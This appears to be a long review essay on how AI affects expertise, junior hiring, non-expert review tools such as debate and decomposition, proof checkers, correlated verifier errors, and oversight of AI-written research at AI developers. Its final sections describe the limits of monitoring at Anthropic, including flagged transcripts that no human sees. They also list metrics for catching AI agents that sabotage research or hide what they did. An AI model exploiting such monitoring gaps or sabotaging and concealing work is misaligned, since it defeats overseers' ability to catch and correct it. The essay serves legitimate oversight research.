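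How long people think before asking for help may matter more for building skill than how often they ask. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults logic puzzles and let some of them give up a fraction of a point to see part of the solution. People improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking, but the number of requests made no clear difference. Results were weaker for the part of the experiment that was randomized, which was how much of a point people lost for getting help. Afterwards, all groups were equally accurate without AI, but those who had lost the least for getting help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never been offered any.

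AI can also help people learn more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let a random subset use AI. On tests without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used it worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. The 9% who had it do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, but they had no advantage when they wrote without it a week later.

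Both groups in that study spent the same amount of time learning and knew they would be tested. Junior employees often have neither condition, because they get another task when they finish one early, and nobody tests what they learned. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were told to finish as fast as possible, which is more typical of work.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Fan reports that students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and that their results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. A general decline in ability would have lowered both, so it is more likely that students used AI when unsupervised and learned less.

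Beginners may also be the least able to learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Perhaps only the senior lawyers could see why the assistant's wording was better.

### Entry-level jobs

Firms can't train people they don't hire, and the studies reviewed in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) link AI to lower junior employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, with no change for senior staff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16% relative fall in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no corresponding fall for senior workers. Other studies report fewer entry-level vacancies in exposed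 white-collar occupations, a smaller share of young workers in exposed sectors, and similar losses in the United Kingdom.

Higher interest rates could explain some of this. Central banks raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, as chatbots were spreading, and costlier borrowing discourages firms from expanding. Many technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and needed fewer recruits afterwards. Stable senior employment doesn't rule out either explanation, because a firm that freezes hiring keeps its senior staff but stops taking on juniors.

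Ide notes that both main estimates hold up after the researchers control for several economy-wide and industry trends, so interest rates or over-hiring are less likely to explain everything. But firms that adopt AI early may also be keener to cut costs for other reasons. Companies' own statements are weak evidence too, because a company can attribute to AI cuts it would have made anyway. For example, *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026), an essay on replacing workers with AI, cites Salesforce's statement that AI had reduced some of its hiring needs.

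Other studies differ on the size of the effect, and even its direction. Johnston and Makridis found that employment and wages rose for younger workers as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and co-authors argue that the data behind this finding may be too coarse to detect the losses. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI displaced young workers in administrative jobs but helped those in production. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers used chatbots widely and reorganised their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings.

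If interest rates are the main cause of the decline in junior hiring, hiring should recover in occupations exposed to AI as borrowing becomes cheaper. If AI is the main cause, junior hiring should keep falling as agents improve, and fastest in the tasks agents do best. The most useful comparison would be between more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, since they share borrowing costs and hiring history.

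### Learning from weaker experts

Counting jobs could miss a decline in training. Ide's model shows how automation could slow the spread of expertise even if every beginner still finds work. The model concerns tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people can't fully write down and must learn by working with someone who has it.

In the model, everyone is first a novice and then an expert. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices therefore accept lower wages to work for the best experts, because they will earn more later. But wages can't fall below zero, and novices have no savings. They also can't borrow against their future skill, because a lender could not repossess it. They can therefore only exchange their labour for training, and automation makes that labour less valuable.

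Suppose there are 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices, and each expert needs two novices. Only the best 500 experts can find enough novices to operate, so they train everyone. An AI system then cuts the number each expert needs to 1.25. The best 500 now take on 625 novices, and the other 375 go to the next-best 300 experts. Every novice still has a job, but more than a third learn from weaker experts and will pass on weaker skills.

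Production rises at first because the AI system does its tasks better than novices did. With Ide's illustrative values for the model, output jumps by 68% when the system arrives, then grows more slowly. Three generations later, it is slightly lower than it would have been without the system. The best experts have too little reason to prevent this, because the novices who would gain most from working with them can't pay to keep the position open.

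Automation can also increase the number of novices trained, by saving experts time. Suppose an expert runs two projects with four novices on each, training eight people. If an AI system replaces one novice per project but saves enough time for the expert to run three projects, the expert trains nine. More novices then learn from the best experts, whose skills spread faster.

In Ide's model, this happens only if the AI does its tasks much better than novices and frees enough of the expert's time. If supervising the remaining novices takes up all of that time, the expert can't add a project, however good the AI is. Agents have improved so much that they probably meet the first condition in many jobs. The second is more doubtful, because agents have given many experts more work to check, and most developers in Newman and colleagues' survey felt that code review had become less like mentoring.

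Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but the employment figures don't show which experts novices work for. The only evidence on that is anecdotes about graduates joining smaller, less prestigious firms. Studies from other settings show that a first job can have lasting effects. Oyer found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and produced less research for years afterwards. Emanuel and coauthors found that young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

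The model assumes that novices learn equally from every task and copy their expert's skill exactly. Ide relaxes both assumptions and finds that automating tasks that novices learn nothing from does no harm, and that novices may learn more when each expert supervises fewer of them. A law firm that automates exhibit numbering loses little training, but it could lose much more by automating first drafts if juniors learn from a partner's corrections to them.

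### The Missing Junior Loop

Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are concerned with how much practice beginners get, rather than whom they learn from. They argue that expertise builds up through routine work, so automating entry-level work reduces the number of people who will later be able to check what machines do. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. In their account, expertise grows with study and practice and decays at a fixed rate. In a simplified form, with study weighted 0.3 and practice 0.7:

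yearly change in expertise = *E*^0.3 × *P*^0.7 − *δ* × *S*

Here *S* is the stock of expertise, *E* is time spent studying, *P* is practice, and *δ* is the rate at which expertise disappears, for example because people forget or retire. Practice includes real work plus simulated work, weighted by how realistic it is, so an hour of simulation with a fidelity of 0.8 counts as 0.8 hours of real practice.

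Expertise stops changing when gains equal losses, so if study stays the same, long-run expertise is proportional to *P*^0.7, where *P* is practice. If agents take over 80% of the work that beginners used to practise on, practice falls to 0.2 of its old amount, and expertise eventually falls to 0.2^0.7, or about 32% of its old level. If simulation with a fidelity of 0.8 then fills half of the lost time, practice rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 of its old amount, and long-run expertise rises to about 63% of its old level.

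The table shows how expertise would fall over time if it decayed at 10% a year. All the numbers are invented.

| Expertise compared with before | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% less practice | 73% | 57% | 42% | 32% |
| The same cut, with simulation for half the lost time | 86% | 77% | 68% | 63% |

Filling all of the lost practice time with simulation would bring long-run expertise back to 89%. More classroom study would help much less. Doubling it would raise long-run expertise from 32% to 40%, and making up for all the lost practice would take about 43 times as much study.

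These results depend heavily on the weight given to practice, which nobody has measured. With a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.7 and without any simulation, the same cut would leave expertise at 62% in the long run. The size of the cut is also uncertain, because using AI for a task doesn't remove all the practice in it. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked the AI assistant only about concepts still wrote their own code and fixed their own errors.

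Expertise declines smoothly in this equation. The gains from study and practice don't depend on how many experts remain, so there is no level below which expertise collapses, and it recovers if practice does. The equation would have such a threshold only if it included another effect, such as beginners learning less because too few experts are left to teach them.

### Can simulation and AI tutors replace learning on the job?

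Catalini, Hui and Wu note that law students already learn from mock trials, and they expect AI to make such simulations cheaper and shorten the time it takes to master a subject. Simulation is particularly useful for training reviewers because an instructor can plant errors in an agent's work and immediately tell trainees which ones they missed, whereas reviewers at work may never learn what they missed. An hour of this practice could teach more than an hour of ordinary reviewing, where serious errors may be rare.

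The best experimental support comes from a trial by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan describes. In it, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about five in six people. The AI gave feedback on people's own attempts instead of responding for them, which fits the results on hints and answers. But learning to respond with empathy is very different from learning to audit accounts, which takes years and a great deal of knowledge.

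A longer trial suggests that tutors should limit how much help learners can request. INSEAD Knowledge describes a 12-week chess programme with more than 200 students. Some received AI tips only at key moments, and others could also ask for help whenever they wanted. Students with help on demand improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A company that gives trainees the same agent its experts use is also giving them help on demand.

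Restricting help too much can also backfire. Fan cites a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, in which the odds that students revised their work were nearly three times as high when AI feedback told them what to change as when it only asked them to reflect. Beginners often didn't know how to act on the reflection prompts.

Using AI early might be better than using it late. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode, law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a trial in which students who used AI early in a legal task did better later, when they no longer had it. The trial had about 100 students, and according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, the comparison group also used AI, but only to edit the final text. The trial therefore compared early use with late use, and doesn't show whether students would have learned more without AI.

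Simulation is probably least realistic in the situations where reviewers most need skill. Exercises built from known errors teach trainees to find those errors, but a new agent may make mistakes that nobody has put into an exercise. Trainees also need to learn things that are hard to simulate, such as which of a client's instructions are out of date, or why an old part of a program works oddly.

Firms can keep some of this learning in real work by having juniors attempt a task before they see the agent's version, then explain the differences to a senior colleague. A firm could check whether that is enough by randomly assigning new recruits to work this way or to use agents freely, then testing both groups without AI after two years. Fan argues that the question remains open because data on how people use AI don't show what they can do without it, and the experiments that test this are small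 and mostly involve students.

### Who would pay for training

Trainees' work used to cover part of the cost of training them. If a trainee costs a firm $80,000 a year and produces work worth $70,000, the firm spends a net $10,000 on training. If an agent can do most of the same work cheaply, the trainee's work may be worth only $20,000 to the firm, which raises the net cost to $60,000. The firm may not recover that money, because the trainee can leave for a competitor once trained. Each firm can save money by hiring people trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, no firm trains new experts.

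Trainees could pay instead, through fees or lower wages, but many could not afford to, and lenders have the same difficulty as in Ide's model. Employers could ask trainees to stay for several years or repay the cost. According to Ide, research by Garicano and Rayo suggests that AI automation leaves experts less time to profit from a trainee's work under such arrangements, but may also make expertise more valuable, which gives trainees more reason to stay and finish learning.

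Governments could also subsidize junior jobs that give access to good mentors, support apprenticeships like medical residencies, or tax some uses of entry-level automation, as Ide suggests. A subsidy for every junior job would be easier to run, but it could pay for jobs in which beginners pass on an agent's work and learn little. A tax would also apply to automation that removes only drudgery, unless officials could tell which tasks beginners learn from.

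Money alone would not be enough, because training also takes time from the experts needed for review. If a trainee needs five hours of an expert's time a week, 50 weeks a year, for three years, the total is 750 hours. Someone who then reviews competently for 20 hours a week makes up that time in about 38 weeks. This is worthwhile for a firm that can wait three years, but a firm already short of reviewers would have to check less work in the meantime.

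## Can AI tools let less expert people do the checking?

Training new experts matters less if AI tools let people with modest knowledge check expert work. In experiments, such tools have made non-experts more accurate at some tasks, mainly when the tools pointed to evidence that people could check themselves. When the tools offered answers, reviewers tended to miss more of the AI's mistakes. Proof checkers for mathematics save experts far more work, but few other fields have similar tools.

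### Decomposition, critique and debate

Decomposition splits a hard judgement into smaller ones that a less expert person can make. Suppose a reviewer must decide whether a debt is too old for a court to enforce. A tool can have the reviewer check whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, whether a sworn statement supports that date, and whether the creditor sued within four years of that date. A law student can check each of these from the file. Choosing the right questions still takes expertise. The faulty fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh describe would pass a checklist that covered the arithmetic but not the number of flies the agent had used.

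In critique, a second AI model reads a piece of work and lists possible faults, ideally pointing to the exact passage. Checking a suspected fault is usually easier than finding one, but AI critics also invent faults, which take time to dismiss. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to find bugs in code, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the AI alone.

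In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and attack each other's case over several rounds. A human judge then picks an answer. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If they are, a judge who could not have found a flaw alone may recognise it once a debater points it out.

Researchers test such methods with an experiment called sandwiching because the model's knowledge lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, non-experts use the method to supervise the model, and researchers compare the results with what experts achieve. If non-experts score 50% unaided and 70% with a tool, and experts score 90%, the tool closes half the gap. But if the model scores 75% alone, the non-experts would have done better to accept all its answers.

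Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2022. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy no longer improves on the model alone once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

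### Experiments with non-expert reviewers

US courts review millions of default judgments a year, rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt case. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them up to ten minutes per case. A random group also had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and quoted the passages behind it. Average accuracy was about 94% with the assistant and 88% without it. The assistant cut errors by almost half, and students who had it worked 26% faster. It helped most when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a date or an amount.

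The checklist may have helped the students as much as the AI did. Even without AI, they rejected 73% of the cases with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, though there were only 11 such cases. The court had granted judgment on all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that serious. Legal academics and court staff wrote the checklist, so the knowledge of a few experts, along with more time per case, may have let beginners catch defects that hurried professionals missed.

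Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested nine kinds of help for people checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unaided people, but people did better than it did on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those sentences, the only help that clearly raised people's accuracy was showing them search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the AI's answer was used where it was confident and a majority vote of people with this evidence was used where it was not.

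In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone.

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In one, 192 people could question an AI model before answering. In the other, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and about half also got AI-written advice on what to look up. Those with the advice scored 73% and the others 74%, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Researching the questions online also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Experts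 had verified the correct answers, which suggests that specialists could have done much better.

Debate has produced modest gains. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, when guessing would give 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Talking to a single model that argued for one answer did not help.

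*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Among people who accepted the scientific consensus, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single AI adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. But such comparisons can overstate debate's advantage. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the single adviser argued for the false statement half the time, and a real assistant would usually be right more often. One-round debate was also among the kinds of help that failed in the Google DeepMind experiments.

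Debaters can also win on style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles. Tricks such as padding and needless jargon shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test, with 3,957 questions, including whether a model is lying and whether an agent's plan is unsafe. People judged the questions unaided, with up to three candidate answers from an AI model, or with an AI model that split the question into subtasks. Three people judged each question under each condition, and the majority answer counted.

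| Task and kind of help | People unaided | People with help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court files, with recommendations and quotations (Worledge and colleagues) | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Fact-checking where the AI was unsure, with evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | 69.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, with an AI to question (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Scientific claims, with a debate (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
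| Safety questions, with candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Safety questions, with subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

People with help clearly outscored the AI only at fact-checking, where the researchers had chosen the sentences that were hardest for the AI. Experts did not take the same test in any of these experiments, so nobody knows how much of the gap between less expert people and experts remains with help.

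AI tools can also prepare people before they review anything. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that novices scored closer to the experts when they were trained on a language model's explanation of the experts' know-how than when they were trained on the experts' own explanation. Only one of the three AI-written versions had this advantage, and the know-how still came from experts.

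### Catching what the AI gets wrong

Oversight depends on how often people are right when the AI is wrong, because a reviewer who agrees with a correct answer adds nothing to accuracy. Average scores can hide a fall in that rate. On questions the AI model had answered wrongly, Shi and colleagues found that unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, while people who saw candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, the AI would get 347 wrong, of which unaided people would get 127 right and people with its help would get 71 right.

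Splitting questions into subtasks had almost the same effect, lowering the rate from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though it raised accuracy overall. The AI had often already filled in the subtasks, including 96% of them in one set of questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers. People also recognised fewer of the unsafe agent plans, 81–85% with help and 90% without it. The study did not assign the kinds of help at random, so other differences between the conditions may explain some of these results.

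The Google DeepMind experiments, which compared separate groups of people, had similar results. Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning helped them when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Showing them only quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. People who see only the evidence still have to make the judgement themselves, so they are less likely to copy the AI's mistake.

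Showing people AI-written arguments for both answers may also help. Recchia and colleagues did this with some participants in the study where people could question the model. These participants were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. A firm that measures a tool only by its reviewers' average accuracy could therefore reject a useful tool, or adopt one that weakens its oversight.

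### Proof checkers

In mathematics, software can check an argument without anyone judging each step. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

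A result from November 2026 shows how much checking these tools can save. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be than classical ones at certain problems. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have also gone through it and understood it.

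Later that month, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, a shape with flat faces. Optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that this proof also passed Lean's checks.

For a proof like this, people only need to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, including how it defines a polyhedron, a path and "short". Lean checks the reasoning. Definitions can still be misleading. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A statement can also include an impossible assumption by mistake, and then anything can be proved from it. Spotting such errors takes someone who knows the subject, but it takes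 them far less time than checking the whole proof. People who want to know why the theorem is true still have to read the proof.

Most work has no such checker because nobody can write down exactly what would make it correct. A contract should protect the client in disputes nobody has foreseen, and a diagnosis depends on facts that may not be in the patient's file. Software is a partial exception, since people can prove that a program meets a formal specification. But someone has to write the specification, and a requirement like "customers find the page easy to use" can't be expressed in formal logic. Ordinary tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

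Catalini, Hui and Wu add in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that some faults take years to appear. Chemists could make the drug thalidomide long before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. The paper argues that short-term measures of success in such fields are easy to satisfy and may conceal the real failure. A tool can confirm that a report on a new drug follows from its data, but not that the trial ran long enough to reveal long-term harm.

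### Blind spots that AI models share

Where no proof checker exists, an organisation may use one AI model to check another. Both models may have learned from similar data, so the checker can miss errors the first model tends to make. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* represents this as a penalty that multiplies the rate at which agents' work drifts away from what people want when AI checks AI. More of the work can then be wrong even though it appears as well checked as before. Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that the penalty is large but do not measure it.

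Shi and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. The errors of two leading models had a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41. People were slightly less accurate than the models, but they could correct more of a model's errors than the other model could.

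Choosing a checker from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models judging which of two responses is better, and found about as much correlation between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. Changing the type of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. Some of these may not be true errors, because the human graders sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

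Shared errors limit what an organisation gains by adding more checks. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a system that releases an answer only if every check accepts it. If checks never reject a right answer, then:

share of released answers that are right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that were right to begin with, and *m* is the share of wrong answers that pass every check. If each check independently misses 30% of errors, two checks miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, more than 9% get through. In Han's worked example, half of the answers start out right and the correlation between checks is 0.3.

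| Number of checks | Released answers that are wrong, independent checks | Released answers that are wrong, correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

If some errors escape every check, adding checks eventually stops helping. Suppose half of the answers are wrong before checking, and one wrong answer in ten has an error of this kind. Then at least 0.05 / 0.55 = 9% of the answers the system releases will be wrong, however many checks it runs.

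These figures illustrate the theory and do not describe a real system, but some evidence suggests that the effect is large. Han cites a study in which nine leading AI judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In another study Han cites, models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own work but caught the same errors in work presented as someone else's.

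A better check uses a different source of evidence, such as running the program, looking up the original document or asking a person who has not seen the AI's verdict. That person must be able to judge the work without help, so tools that make reviewers copy the AI also make those reviewers less useful as an independent check.

### Who vouches for the tools

Somebody has to find out how often a tool is wrong, and AI models can't do this by themselves. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves this for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When stated confidence is 90%, one model might be right 90% of the time and another only 60%. Their outputs could look identical, so telling them apart requires the true answers, and a second model's opinion can't replace those.

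In fields without an answer key, the true answers usually have to come from experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a way to use their time sparingly. Several experts grade the same AI responses without seeing each other's grades. If they disagree too often, senior experts look for ambiguities in the grading standards and fix them. Once the experts agree well enough, the developers test whether an automated judge reproduces their decisions. The judge can then grade far more responses than the experts could.

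The Los Angeles court shows roughly how much expert time such tools could save. It sends staff as many as 30,000 debt cases a year, which take 2,000 hours at four minutes each. Suppose law students with an AI assistant checked every case and experts rechecked a random 5%, spending 14 minutes on each, about as long as the research assistants who prepared the study's answer key spent per case. The experts would need 350 hours, plus time to write the checklist, train the students and decide disputed cases. Instead of searching every file, they would decide what the students should look for and whether the results were good enough.

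A shortage of experts would limit the volume of checking much less under this arrangement, but each remaining expert's mistakes would matter more. If the checklist left out a legal requirement, students could miss it in every file, and experts who rechecked cases against the same checklist would miss it too. The court would need at least one expert who sometimes read a case from scratch.

The testing also has to continue, because a new version of the model may make different mistakes, and the Google DeepMind experiments showed that help can stop working as the people using it improve. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect top experts to gather in a few large firms that vouch for AI work and pay when it fails. If they are right, tools would let many more people take part in checking, while fewer experts would decide whether the tools could be trusted.

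## Who can check AI-written research at AI developers?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models rely on a small number of researchers who know how. AI agents now write most of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and do a growing share of the research, so these researchers have far more to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a flaw in research can end up in a trained model, where it may go undetected and where fixing it means retraining the model. Outside evaluators can do some of the checking, but there are few of them, and demand for audits is rising quickly.

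### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent in early 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company counts the lines in production that it can trace to Claude. The rest includes lines by Claude that it couldn't trace and code that ordinary software generated, so people wrote only part of it. Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October securities filing.

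A share of lines doesn't show who decided what to build or how, so Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

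IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI R&D. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously but at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

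Claude rated its own role, which is an obvious weakness. The definition matters more for oversight because, as Bodkin and colleagues note, a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. The 26% figure therefore does not measure how much of the research anyone has properly checked.

Anthropic's monitoring figures show how little people see. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and IT之家 reports that a live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only the 50 or so that the software ranks highest reach a human reviewer, about one in 2,000 of those flagged, so nobody sees a serious case that it ranks too low.

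Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested this review on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks in use at the time had missed these bugs, so catching a third is an improvement, but someone else would still have had to find the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a model.

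### What Anthropic's engineers say about supervising Claude

In August 2025, when Claude did much less of the work, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to it. They stayed closely involved in the rest, especially when mistakes would be serious.

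Some Anthropic staff worried about losing the coding skills they needed to check Claude's work, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One engineer said that fixing a difficult bug by hand used to involve reading a lot of code unrelated to the bug, which taught them how the whole system worked, whereas Claude takes people straight to the bug. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a solution that was clever but dangerous in a way only someone with experience would recognise.

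Others were less concerned. One said their skills were fading but would come back if needed, and some practised without Claude to maintain theirs. Juniors asked senior colleagues fewer questions. A senior engineer found this sad, but thought the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

These are opinions, and the study did not test whether anyone had become worse at finding errors. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The interviews also predate most of the automation. By May 2026 one employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic published both accounts, but they don't show how common such experiences are.

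Anthropic also reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year earlier, and treats this as evidence that Claude's work has improved. That is probably true, but staff who understood less of what Claude was doing would also interrupt it less, so the company would need to test their understanding separately.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues describe a gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. This gap can have more than one cause. Suppose a team's work needs 400 hours of checking a week, and its members could do 300 but do only 200 because they have a deadline. Of the 200 missing hours, 100 are due to a shortage of people able to check the work and 100 to the decision to put the deadline first. Hiring more reviewers would help only with the shortage.

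Automation could change the gap in either direction.

| | How automation could narrow the gap | How automation could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Agents do routine work, which frees researchers to check | Companies employ fewer researchers, or faster progress leaves less time for each decision |
| Understanding | Agents leave detailed records of what they did | Researchers lose hands-on knowledge, and AI-made results become harder to follow |
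| Tools | Software can watch agents constantly, which human staff would not accept | Checks designed for human mistakes may miss the mistakes AI makes |
| Need for oversight | Agents may make fewer errors than people | Agents produce more work, may make more errors, and may raise the stakes of each decision |

Some of the benefits depend on how companies use them. Researchers can spend the time they save on making models more capable, which creates more work to check. Detailed records help only if a person or a reliable monitor reads them.

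At Anthropic, the volume of code has grown faster than people's capacity to review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. This implies that changes still wait for a person to review them. Anthropic could remove the bottleneck by letting more changes through without human review. The customer-support software company that He and colleagues studied did this, but at Anthropic it would widen the oversight gap unless the skipped reviews were unnecessary.

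Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of the same pressure in open-source projects run by AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per line fell by 64% on changes with signs of AI use and by 54% on other changes. These figures may exaggerate the loss of attention, because reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before on much more code. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code, which would reduce comments per line by about 65% if the number of comments stayed the same.

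### Measuring the gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research. Several mainly measure what AI can do and how much companies use it. Six of them relate most directly to oversight.

| Metric | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight systems catch | Whether the company could detect an agent working against it | Does not show whether agents would try this unprompted |
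| AI's role in major decisions, from staff surveys | How much depends on AI, and what oversight it gets | Staff may understate AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | Hours spent checking AI output | Does not capture mental effort |
| Defects in AI-written work, by level of human review | Whether errors are getting past reviewers | Counts only defects that someone finds |
| Incidents in which AI undermined real research | Whether agents need closer oversight | Agents may hide what they did |
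| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether the pool of reviewers is shrinking | Staff numbers change for many other reasons |

Tracking defects would take the most effort of these, but it would also be the most informative because it compares errors with the checking the work received. Companies already have staff numbers, but these could stay high or even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable as long as some essential step still needs them. Fewer researchers could understand any given part of a company's system even as the company employs more of them.

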